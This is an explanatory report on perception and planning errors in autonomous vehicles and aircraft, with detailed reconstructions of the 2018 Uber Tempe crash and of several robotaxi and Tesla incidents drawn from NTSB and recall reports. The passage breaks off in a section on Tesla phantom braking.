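# Hallucination in Autonomous Vehicles and Aircraft: How Perception and Planning Errors Become Safety Incidents

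## What counts as a hallucination in a machine that drives or flies

In automated driving and flight, a hallucination is a report of something that does not exist, such as a pedestrian on an empty road, that the rest of the machine's software treats as fact. Engineers borrowed the word from psychology and from the study of chatbots, and they disagree about how broadly to apply it. A self-driving car or an autopilot acts on a description of the world that software assembles from sensor readings many times a second. When the description is wrong, the machine can brake for nothing or drive into something solid. A *perception error* is any false, missing, misplaced or late report about the surroundings. A *planning error* is a wrong action that follows a correct report.

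### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, on a shopping street. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb 40 metres ahead, and a woman is about to walk out from behind it. The car will reach the van in just under three seconds.

Cameras record light and colour, radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. These readings are only pixels, distances and speeds. Perception software infers from them that there is a van and a woman, and lists each object with a class, a position, a speed and a time. Prediction software then forecasts what each object will do over the next few seconds. Here, the van will stay where it is and the woman will probably enter the lane. Planning software compares the paths open to the car under those forecasts and picks one, in this case to slow down. Control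 software converts the path into brake pressure and steering angle, and the process repeats with new readings.

Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early error easily carries through to later stages. If a woman is missing from the list of detected objects, the best plan based on that list is to keep driving.

Researchers divide the chain in different ways. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) divides it into machine perception, machine control (which includes planning and decision-making) and machine actuators. Some newer designs have almost no separate stages. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the car industry towards "end-to-end" approaches that work from raw sensor input. Unless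 the designers of such a network add an object list, engineers have no place to look for a phantom object.

### The kinds of error

The street scene can go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Kind of error | Stage | What happens in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | Perception | The list contains a pedestrian, the lane is empty, and the car brakes hard in front of the driver behind |
| Missed detection | Perception | The woman is in the lane and the list does not contain her |
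| Wrong class | Perception | The list has her as a cyclist, so the forecast moves her at cycling speed |
| Wrong position | Perception | The list puts her on the pavement, two metres from where she is |
| Delay | Perception | The entry is accurate but half a second old |
| Wrong forecast | Prediction | The list is right, and the software predicts that she will wait |
| Wrong choice of action | Planning | List and forecast are right, and the car swerves into oncoming traffic when it could have braked |

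Small errors in angle or timing can matter. Temperature changes or a knock can shift a camera's calibration, and an angular error of 5 degrees shifts the perceived position of an object 30 metres away by about 2.6 metres to the side. That is enough to make a cyclist in the car's path appear to be outside it, or the reverse. An overloaded processor can delay a report. Nascimento and colleagues studied delays of 0.29 and 0.58 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 4 and 8 metres. They also distinguish a single missed object from a *blind region*, a whole area the sensors don't cover, for instance because of where the manufacturer mounted them.

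Real cases seldom fit neatly into one row. Nascimento and colleagues show a case in which an insect was on the lens of a car's rear camera, and the software that builds the car's all-round view drew a giant fly blocking the surroundings. The fly was real, but the software got its size and position wrong.

Two crashes involving robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, show that errors can cause a collision even when the software hasn't invented an object. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay by a former senior safety adviser to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, discusses both. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its software had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, which makes this a position error. In June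 2022 another Cruise car was halfway through a left turn when its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, although that car was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction, and the other car hit it. The forecast was wrong, and so was the response of stopping in the other car's path. The wrong forecast counts as part of a planning error because the software had described the current scene correctly.

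### The dispute over the word

Drawing on psychology, Nascimento and colleagues define a machine hallucination as a perception failure that takes the form of an experience "without corresponding environmental stimuli" but as strong and clear as a genuine one. They classify hallucinations by the information that reaches the control system, regardless of which fault produced it, and list six types: phantom objects, missed detections, blind regions, two kinds of position drift, and latency. They count misclassified objects as phantoms.

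The list includes errors that fall outside the definition. A missed pedestrian is a stimulus without an experience, the reverse of what the definition describes, and a late report has a real cause. Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no universal definition. They grouped these errors together so that they could corrupt the input to the control system in a simulator without modeling the sensor or network at fault.

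Research on vision-language models, which take images and produce text, is similarly loose with the term. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues define hallucination in the usual way, as nonsensical or unfaithful output, and then include three things under it in driving: reports of objects that are absent, omissions of real objects, and refusals to process the image. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a test of driving models that write out their reasoning, uses the word in a sense closer to its everyday one. The hallucinations it describes are inventions, such as a car that doesn't exist, or a stopped car that the model describes as overtaking in the left lane.

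There is a decent case for using "hallucination" in the wide sense, which includes missed objects as well as phantoms. Failing to detect the woman in the street is dangerous too, and safety engineers have to deal with both kinds of error. But using one word for both can obscure a trade-off. Engineers can reduce phantoms by requiring stronger evidence before adding an object to the list, but this usually causes more misses. A "hallucination rate" that adds the two together could stay flat while the car went from braking needlessly to hitting things. Rates from two papers also can't be compared if only one counts omissions.

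This report therefore uses "hallucination" in the narrow sense, for a perception or language output that the system treats as fact but that matches nothing in the world. Misses and delays are perception errors. Some cases are borderline. If the software places the woman two metres to the left of where she stands, one could call that a phantom in one spot and a miss in another. It counts here as a wrong position, because a real person triggered the detection.

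### What the chatbot comparison explains

In the IEEE Spectrum essay, the former adviser argues that the AI in cars works on the same principles as ChatGPT. Both are trained on many examples and use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input.

A trained network gives an answer for an unfamiliar scene in the same format as for a familiar one, so the output passed to the next stage may contain no warning that the scene is unfamiliar. Small changes in the input can also matter a great deal. Reordering the words of a prompt can change a chatbot's reply, and according to the essay, a car may handle the same piece of road well in the morning and badly in the afternoon, possibly because the sun has moved.

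The comparison is weaker when it comes to the causes of errors. Nascimento and colleagues list faults unrelated to statistical guessing, such as physical damage to an image sensor, a bit flipped by electromagnetic interference, and a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. Hand-written rules produce false alarms too. TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend, runs on logic that engineers wrote, and Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that it often generates false-positive alerts. The essay's main example, *phantom braking*, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, resembles a chatbot's invention, but the former adviser calls its cause "still a mystery".

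Unlike a chatbot working from its training alone, a car also has a second measurement of the same scene. Lidar data can contradict camera data within the same fraction of a second. In the bus crash, by the essay's account, the lidar had detected the bus correctly and the software rejected the data. Better training on bus shapes is therefore one possible remedy, and another is a different rule for what the software does when sensors disagree.

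### Who is supervising

The harm a false report does depends partly on whether anyone can overrule it. The standards body SAE International sorts road vehicles into six levels on this basis. At Level 0 the driver does everything. Levels 1 and 2 are *driver assistance*, in which the system handles either steering or speed (Level 1) or both (Level 2) while the driver watches the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards the vehicle has an *automated driving system*, which does the whole driving task within set conditions and without supervision. A person must still take over on request at Level 3, but a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 would mean driving anywhere a person could, and no system had reached it by late 2025.

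Product names don't reliably indicate a vehicle's level of automation. The Full Self-Driving system that Tesla sells to car owners is Level 2, while the robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are Level 4.

A system's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds or flight conditions for which engineers built it. Mercedes-Benz, for example, offered a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 64 km/h. The company withdrew it in January 2026 in favour of a forthcoming Level 2 system. A perception error inside the domain is a defect in the system, while an error outside it raises the question of why the system was operating there.

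A supervising driver is less of a safeguard than the levels suggest. Nascimento and colleagues point out that people who act as the fallback often lose vigilance and respond late. Even an attentive driver may not have time to cancel a sudden stop before being hit from behind.

Aviation has its own scale for the relation between an AI system and its user. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set it out in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions, and Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. Level 3, advanced automation, involves little or no human intervention in real time. Level 2 on this scale is therefore not equivalent to Level 2 for cars.

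### Where learned software is in use

A *learned component* is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Such components are common in cars. Nascimento and colleagues describe machine perception as heavily reliant on AI, and Mahawatta Dona and colleagues report that carmakers increasingly build AI into decision-making and driver assistance too. The trend towards one large network was under way by 2024, when Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace*, called version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving a significant step towards end-to-end AI. Researchers are also testing *vision-language-action models*, which take images and text and output driving actions, often with a written explanation that may itself contain made-up details.

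At the other extreme, commercial aircraft contained no AI components in November 2024, even in the entertainment system, according to Luettig and colleagues. By July 2026 the industry was widely using machine learning on the ground to plan flights, spot worn parts from sensor data, and find dents and cracks in photographs. But *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reported that the industry was not using it to make flight-critical decisions. When an airliner's systems act on a false report today, the error probably comes from a sensor or from hand-written logic.

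The obstacle is the kind of proof that aviation requires. Developers must trace each function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Nobody writes down a trained network's decision paths, so there is much less to trace. Aviation assigns software a design assurance level based on the consequences of its failure, from A for catastrophic ones down to E. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center report that developers have reconciled learned components with the established process only up to level C, and only for select uses such as classifying runway signs.

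One candidate at that level comes from Airbus Helicopters. Helicopters have no weight sensor, so crews rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the weights of the airframe, fuel, crew and payload. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) replaces that sum with a network that reads 14 flight parameters over about 12 seconds of take-off. Its average error must be below 3 per cent of maximum take-off weight. The operational design domain sets a permitted range for each parameter, and the software must mark its output as invalid if any parameter falls outside its range. The network has run on existing avionics computers but is still some way from entering service. An error in its output would be a wrong weight rather than a phantom or missing object.

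The collision avoidance logic of ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II, comes from mathematical optimisation. A program scores every possible advisory in every encounter and stores the scores in tables. Readers can easily miss this because so much research on neural networks in aviation uses collision avoidance as an example. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than avionics computers can hold, and Christensen and colleagues are among the researchers trying to compress them with neural networks. The compressed versions they work on are open-source proofs of concept.

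EASA's conference paper lists assistance to aircrew among the uses that people are "exploring", and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported demonstrations of cockpit systems in Cologne that same month. EASA (2026) went further in June 2026, when it put out for comment a draft that extends its guidance to Level 3, including operations with no human user present. EASA wrote in its AI roadmap of May 2023 that certification projects were already applying some of the earlier guidance through special conditions, which are extra requirements that a regulator sets when existing rules do not cover a new technology.

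## How to trace an error from sensor to impact

An investigator starts from a collision and works backwards to find which stage of the software went wrong and when it became too late to recover. The method has four steps:

1. Fix the moment of impact.
2. List what the software reported about the scene at each earlier moment, and what the car did in response.
3. Work out the last moment at which braking would have prevented the collision.
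4. Find what used up the time before that deadline.

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 is one of the few with a public record detailed enough to practise on. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's logs, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

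### What the software reported

Investigators time every other event backward from the impact, so an error in the impact time shifts the whole timeline. In Tempe, they checked that Uber's recorders and the ones Volvo builds into the car agreed on the car's motion. Early figures can still change. The agency's preliminary account put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds, and the final report changed these to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. The car was covering about two metres every tenth of a second.

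Dashboard video is a poor substitute for the logs. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but on the video she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, shoes first, which makes the crash look unavoidable. The video also clearly understates how far a person could see under the streetlights. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same SUV slowly towards a colleague in similar dark clothing and reported seeing her from 637 feet, though the officer knew someone would be there.

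The log of what the software reported reads as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stays where it is | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Drives along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two forecasts above | None |
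| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Rides along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

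From 1.5 seconds onwards, the car slowed slightly for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

She was always on the object list, but the software gave her the wrong class and then forecast the wrong path. This was neither a missed detection nor a hallucination in the narrow sense. A design choice linked the two errors. The software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as driving along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. Each time the class changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay put. It therefore predicted that a woman walking across the road would stay still or travel parallel to the car.

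The NTSB gives two slightly different accounts that bear on whether the right classification would have saved her. In its factual section, it attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the fact that she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. In its analysis section, it says the software could identify pedestrians in such places but would not assign them the goal of crossing. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction. The difference matters for the repair because engineers can delete a bad rule, but doing so would not fix unreliable recognition.

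Uber later changed its software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. The second change is probably more valuable, because the history helps predict an object's path even when the classification is wrong. An object that has moved sideways for three seconds will probably keep moving sideways.

### The last moment to brake

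A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in *v*/2*a* seconds, so to avoid a collision it must start braking at least that long before it would otherwise hit the obstacle.

The Uber car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) when its software recognised the hazard. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², so the car needed about 27 metres to stop (19.3² ÷ 14). To stop in time, it had to start braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The software recognised the hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, about 0.2 seconds too late, but braking then would still have cut the impact speed to about 16 mph.

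That calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, but Uber had also capped *jerk*, the rate at which braking builds up, at 5 m/s³, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. The car itself could far exceed both caps, and in police tests on that stretch of road its braking averaged 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². The deadline depends heavily on which of these limits the calculation uses.

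| Braking assumed | Distance to stop | Latest start before impact | Result of starting at 1.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's full capability, at once | 21 m | 1.1 s | Stops about 2 m short of her |
| Uber's 7 m/s² cap, at once | 27 m | 1.4 s | Hits her at about 16 mph |
| Uber's 7 m/s² cap, with its jerk cap | 40 m | 2.1 s | Hits her at about 34 mph |

These figures are simple arithmetic on the NTSB's recorded speeds; the NTSB did not publish them. They assume a steady 43.2 mph until the brakes come on. The car was already slowing for its turn, so it was about a metre closer to the point of impact than a steady speed implies, which adds roughly 1 mph to the two impact speeds.

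The bottom row shows that removing the one-second hold on braking would have changed little by itself, though the hold was a bad design and is the detail that most invites blame. The software braked hard only when it could avoid a collision entirely, and at 1.2 seconds before impact it could no longer do that within the caps. Even if Uber had also let it brake just to soften the impact, the jerk cap would have meant that the car still hit Herzberg at about 34 mph instead of 39. Uber raised that cap to 20 m/s³ after the crash. With that setting, braking from 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

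The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully no later than 2.0 seconds before impact, or 1.9 seconds after leaving the bend before the crash site. The top row of the table gives a deadline of 1.1 seconds before impact for the same braking force. The difference seems to come from a footnote in which the agency gives the car's stopping time as 2.1 seconds. A car that doesn't brake covers the same distance in half that time, because it doesn't slow down. The NTSB's deadline therefore leaves about a second to spare, which strengthens its conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

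The car does not have to stop completely either, because if it arrives later, the pedestrian may have left the lane. Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off that night, would have handled 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at almost exactly the system's stated limit for pedestrians, 43 mph. In physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

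### What used up the time

The software had 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact. For the first 4.4 seconds it did not identify a hazard, and for the next second it withheld braking. In the remaining 0.2 seconds, even the maximum permitted braking would have reduced the speed by only about 3 mph.

For most of the 4.4 seconds, the software kept changing how it classified Herzberg. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it placed her partly in the car's lane, classified her as stationary and planned to steer round her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked. Instant braking at 7 m/s² would just have stopped the car in time if it began at the start of this last 0.3-second interval, but not at the end.

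Uber called the one-second hold *action suppression*. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking or jerk beyond the caps. Uber introduced it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator got no alert when the second began.

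Afterwards, if the car could still avoid the collision entirely within the caps, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, with no braking aimed at reducing the force of the impact. This design is hard to defend because a stationary obstacle that already requires more than 7 m/s² of braking will require even more a second later, so hard braking would rarely have been available for a real obstacle that stayed in the lane. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but it objected to combining the suppression with a design that would not brake just to soften a crash.

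Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This supports the diagnosis that the original software lost time in forecasting her path. But Uber's engineers knew the details of the crash by then, so the simulation is much weaker evidence of how the new software would treat the next pedestrian who does something unusual.

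### Why nothing else caught the error

The technical causes described so far explain how the software got from correct sensor readings to the wrong action. Organisational causes explain why software with those faults was driving on a public road at 44 mph without an effective backup. An investigation needs to identify both because they lead to different repairs. Better tracking would have prevented this crash, while a working backup might also have prevented crashes that nobody had foreseen.

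The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

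Uber's management had made that kind of lapse more likely. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. In the reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

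Switching off Volvo's emergency braking was an organisational decision, made for two technical reasons. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not choose between two sets of commands. Both problems were real, but Uber could have solved them before it put the cars on the road. Uber and Volvo had solved them by the time testing resumed that December, nine months after the crash.

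The missing forecast for people crossing away from crosswalks was also an organisational problem. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Their training included rehearsals with motorised dummies for this hazard, even though Uber's forecasting software left it out. At the time, Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

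The NTSB's ranking of these causes is open to question. In the same report, it cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and it calls the operator's distraction a typical effect. If her lapse was so predictable, the case against the design that relied on her attention is stronger than the case against her. The NTSB did list Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against inattention as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

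### A collision that may involve no perception error

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from 3 March, describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the far side of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph and braked but struck her near its front-right headlight.

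Waymo said its software "immediately detected the individual" as she began to emerge and that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* from CarComplaints. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the approach speed and the braking but doesn't give the time of detection or the speed at impact, so Waymo's statement is the only source for those two claims. The report also states no probable cause. Investigators can check the detection claim by comparing when the girl comes into view in a school surveillance camera's footage with when the car's log first lists her.

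If Waymo's account is right, the trace is very different from the one in Tempe. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres, and a full stop would have taken 4.1 metres. By this estimate, the software wasted little or no time, but the girl appeared so close to the car that it was half a metre short of the distance it needed to stop.

The next step is to examine the approach speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slowed from 17 to 6 mph in the space available would have stopped in the same space from any speed below about 16 mph. This holds for any constant rate of braking, provided the girl appeared at the same distance. The car was well within the 25-mph limit, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and at 15 mph the car might not have hit her.

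On 28 January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026). A planner can have an accurate list of every visible object and still drive too fast past a row of cars that could be hiding a child. If NHTSA decides that 17 mph was too fast there, the fault will be in planning.

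According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo offered a more flattering comparison, saying that its peer-reviewed model has a fully attentive human driver hitting the girl at about 14 mph "in this same situation". If both braked equally hard, the human would have reacted about 0.3 seconds later than the car, which is believable. But the comparison appears to start the human at the same 17 mph, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

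Many collisions give even less reason to suspect a perception error. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's reports to the regulator on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a red light. A perception error is unlikely to have contributed to those 24. Another 13 were rear-end crashes into a moving Waymo, which are less clear-cut because a car that brakes for a phantom object can also be hit from behind. The crash summary may not show whether this happened, so an investigator needs the object list from the seconds before the car slowed down.

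## What went wrong in road incidents

Most of the public evidence about errors in driving software comes from NTSB crash reports and manufacturers' recall reports. The NTSB investigates a few crashes in depth and names a probable cause for each. Manufacturers file a recall report with NHTSA once they decide that a product has a safety defect. A robotaxi recall rarely requires a workshop visit, because the company owns the whole fleet and has usually changed the software before it files the report.

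The table sorts the main incidents by where the error arose, as far as those documents allow.

| Incident | Where the error arose | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla under a trailer, Williston, 2016 | Perception: trailer missed or disregarded | Driver killed |
| Tesla into a barrier, Mountain View, 2018 | Perception: probably a misread lane, then a missed barrier | Driver killed |
| Zoox robotaxi in smoke, 2026 | Perception: smoke missed | None |
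| Cruise robotaxi into a bus, 2023 | Between perception and forecast: wrong motion for a hidden part | Low-speed collision |
| Two Waymo robotaxis into a towed pickup, 2023 | Forecast | Two low-speed collisions |
| Tesla braking complaints, from late 2021 | Probably perception: phantom objects | No known collisions |
| Cruise and Zoox hard braking, 2021 to 2024 | Mixed | 14 collisions, 7 with injuries |
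| Waymo robotaxi into floodwater, 2026 | Planning | Empty car swept away |
| Waymo robotaxi into a utility pole, 2024 | Mixed: perception score, map and planning | Damage to the car |
| Waymo robotaxis in freeway construction zones, 2026 | Mixed: perception and planning | None |

### Objects that the software missed

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The Tesla's driver was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance package, to hold the car's speed and lane. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof, and the driver died. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate.

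The software's output is harder to establish in this crash than in the Tempe crash, where the logs recorded a class and a forecast for each moment. NHTSA, which ran its own inquiry, also found that the emergency braking system had given no warning. The lack of a warning could mean either that the software never listed the trailer as an object or that it listed the trailer and then dismissed it as harmless, for example as an overhead sign. The NTSB included data recorders for automated vehicles among the safety issues that the crash raised.

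The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design let him stop paying attention for long periods. The finding doesn't mention the car's failure to detect the trailer. The report discusses the warning and braking systems under factors that did not affect the crash, which makes sense only if nobody expected them to handle a trailer crossing the road. The safety issues it raised for driver assistance therefore concerned where drivers can use such a system and how a car can tell whether its driver is attentive.

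Those concerns were reasonable, but they did not address the detection problem. On 1 March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and lost its roof in the same way, as the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes.

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was approaching a *gore*, the paved wedge between a freeway's main lanes and an exit ramp, in Mountain View, California, when the software seems to have made two errors in a row. The car moved left out of its lane, drove along the wedge and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) lists the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the gore "due to system limitations"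 and the driver not reacting, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

Photographs in the report show a faded lane marking at the site, so the lane-keeping software may have followed the wrong line. That would explain the steering but not the failure to brake for a barrier straight ahead. The car sped up and neither braked nor steered away, according to Cars.com's summary of the preliminary findings, *NTSB Reports Tesla Model X Accelerated Into Barrier in Fatal Crash*. Its software probably either failed to detect the barrier or detected it and discounted it.

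The NTSB's photographs show one correction to the road, chevrons across the gore that were not there before the crash. An earlier collision had also wrecked the crash attenuator, a cushion that absorbs impact energy, at the end of the barrier, and nobody had replaced it. The NTSB found that this made the driver's injuries worse.

Smoke is hard for software to detect because it has no firm edge or position and it hides whatever is behind it. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the car drove into the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out. The crews put out traffic cones, which blocked two of the three lanes, only after the car was out.

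Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled all 105 of its driverless cars and on 15 July sent them new software that it says improves their existing ability to detect smoke. It also strengthened its measures to keep cars away from active fires. This second step is useful because it doesn't depend on the detector, but Zoox must learn of a fire before a car reaches it. Zoox says it found no other event of this kind. A week earlier, the top US car safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Cars using Tesla's driver assistance have also crashed in poor visibility.

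A car can also lose track of an object after detecting it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes an e-scooter rider who ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move. A person lying against the side of a car is close to the worst case for sensors aimed outward at traffic. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, which shows the danger.

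### Vehicles that the software saw and misread

The Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of a San Francisco bus in March 2023 had detected the bus. It was an articulated bus, with two rigid sections joined by a flexible one. The company's account is in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023):

1. The bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, and the software detected both sections.
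2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one.
3. The bus slowed down.
4. The software continued to estimate the motion of the hidden front section, and had it still moving forward.
5. It assumed that the rear section would follow the front, so it began braking too late.

The car was doing about 10 mph, and Autoblog (2023) called the crash a fender bender. Two days later Cruise updated the software on all its cars, and the recall covered 300 of them.

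The IEEE Spectrum essay attributes the error to an assumption about the length of the bus. The recall report, which is more detailed, attributes it to an assumption about the bus's motion. In both accounts, the software gave more weight to an assumption than to its sensor data.

The error is hard to classify as perception or prediction. The front section of the bus was real, not a phantom object, but the software wrongly treated it as still moving. That mistake is a perception error, though Cruise calls it a prediction problem. In practice, one led directly to the other. Cruise introduced the fault in a release dated 12 January 2023, so earlier good performance around buses would not have been evidence about the version that crashed.

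On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, a clearer case of a wrong forecast. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, and the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned to one side, so it travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck. The tow truck was driving straight along a turn lane, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the first robotaxi approached from behind in that next lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second robotaxi hit the pickup too.

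Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo does not say what the prediction was, but it may have been that the pickup would swing into line, or go where its wheels or bonnet pointed. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and eventually recalled 444 vehicles.

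Waymo called the towing arrangement "exceptionally rare", and it probably is. But every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one robotaxi misjudges a towed pickup moving through a city, the next one to encounter it will probably do the same until someone changes the software or removes the pickup. A human driver's mistake is a much weaker predictor of what the next driver will do.

The forecast for the bus relied on how such objects usually move, as did the forecasts in Tempe, and the forecast for the pickup may have too. A car needs these assumptions to anticipate what others will do, but they become dangerous when they outweigh several seconds of measurements that contradict them.

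### Braking for nothing

Starting in November 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners complained to NHTSA that their cars slowed sharply on clear roads. The agency had 354 complaints in February 2022, when it opened an inquiry covering an estimated 416,000 cars (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). It had 758 by 4 May, when it wrote to Tesla for data (NHTSA, 2022).

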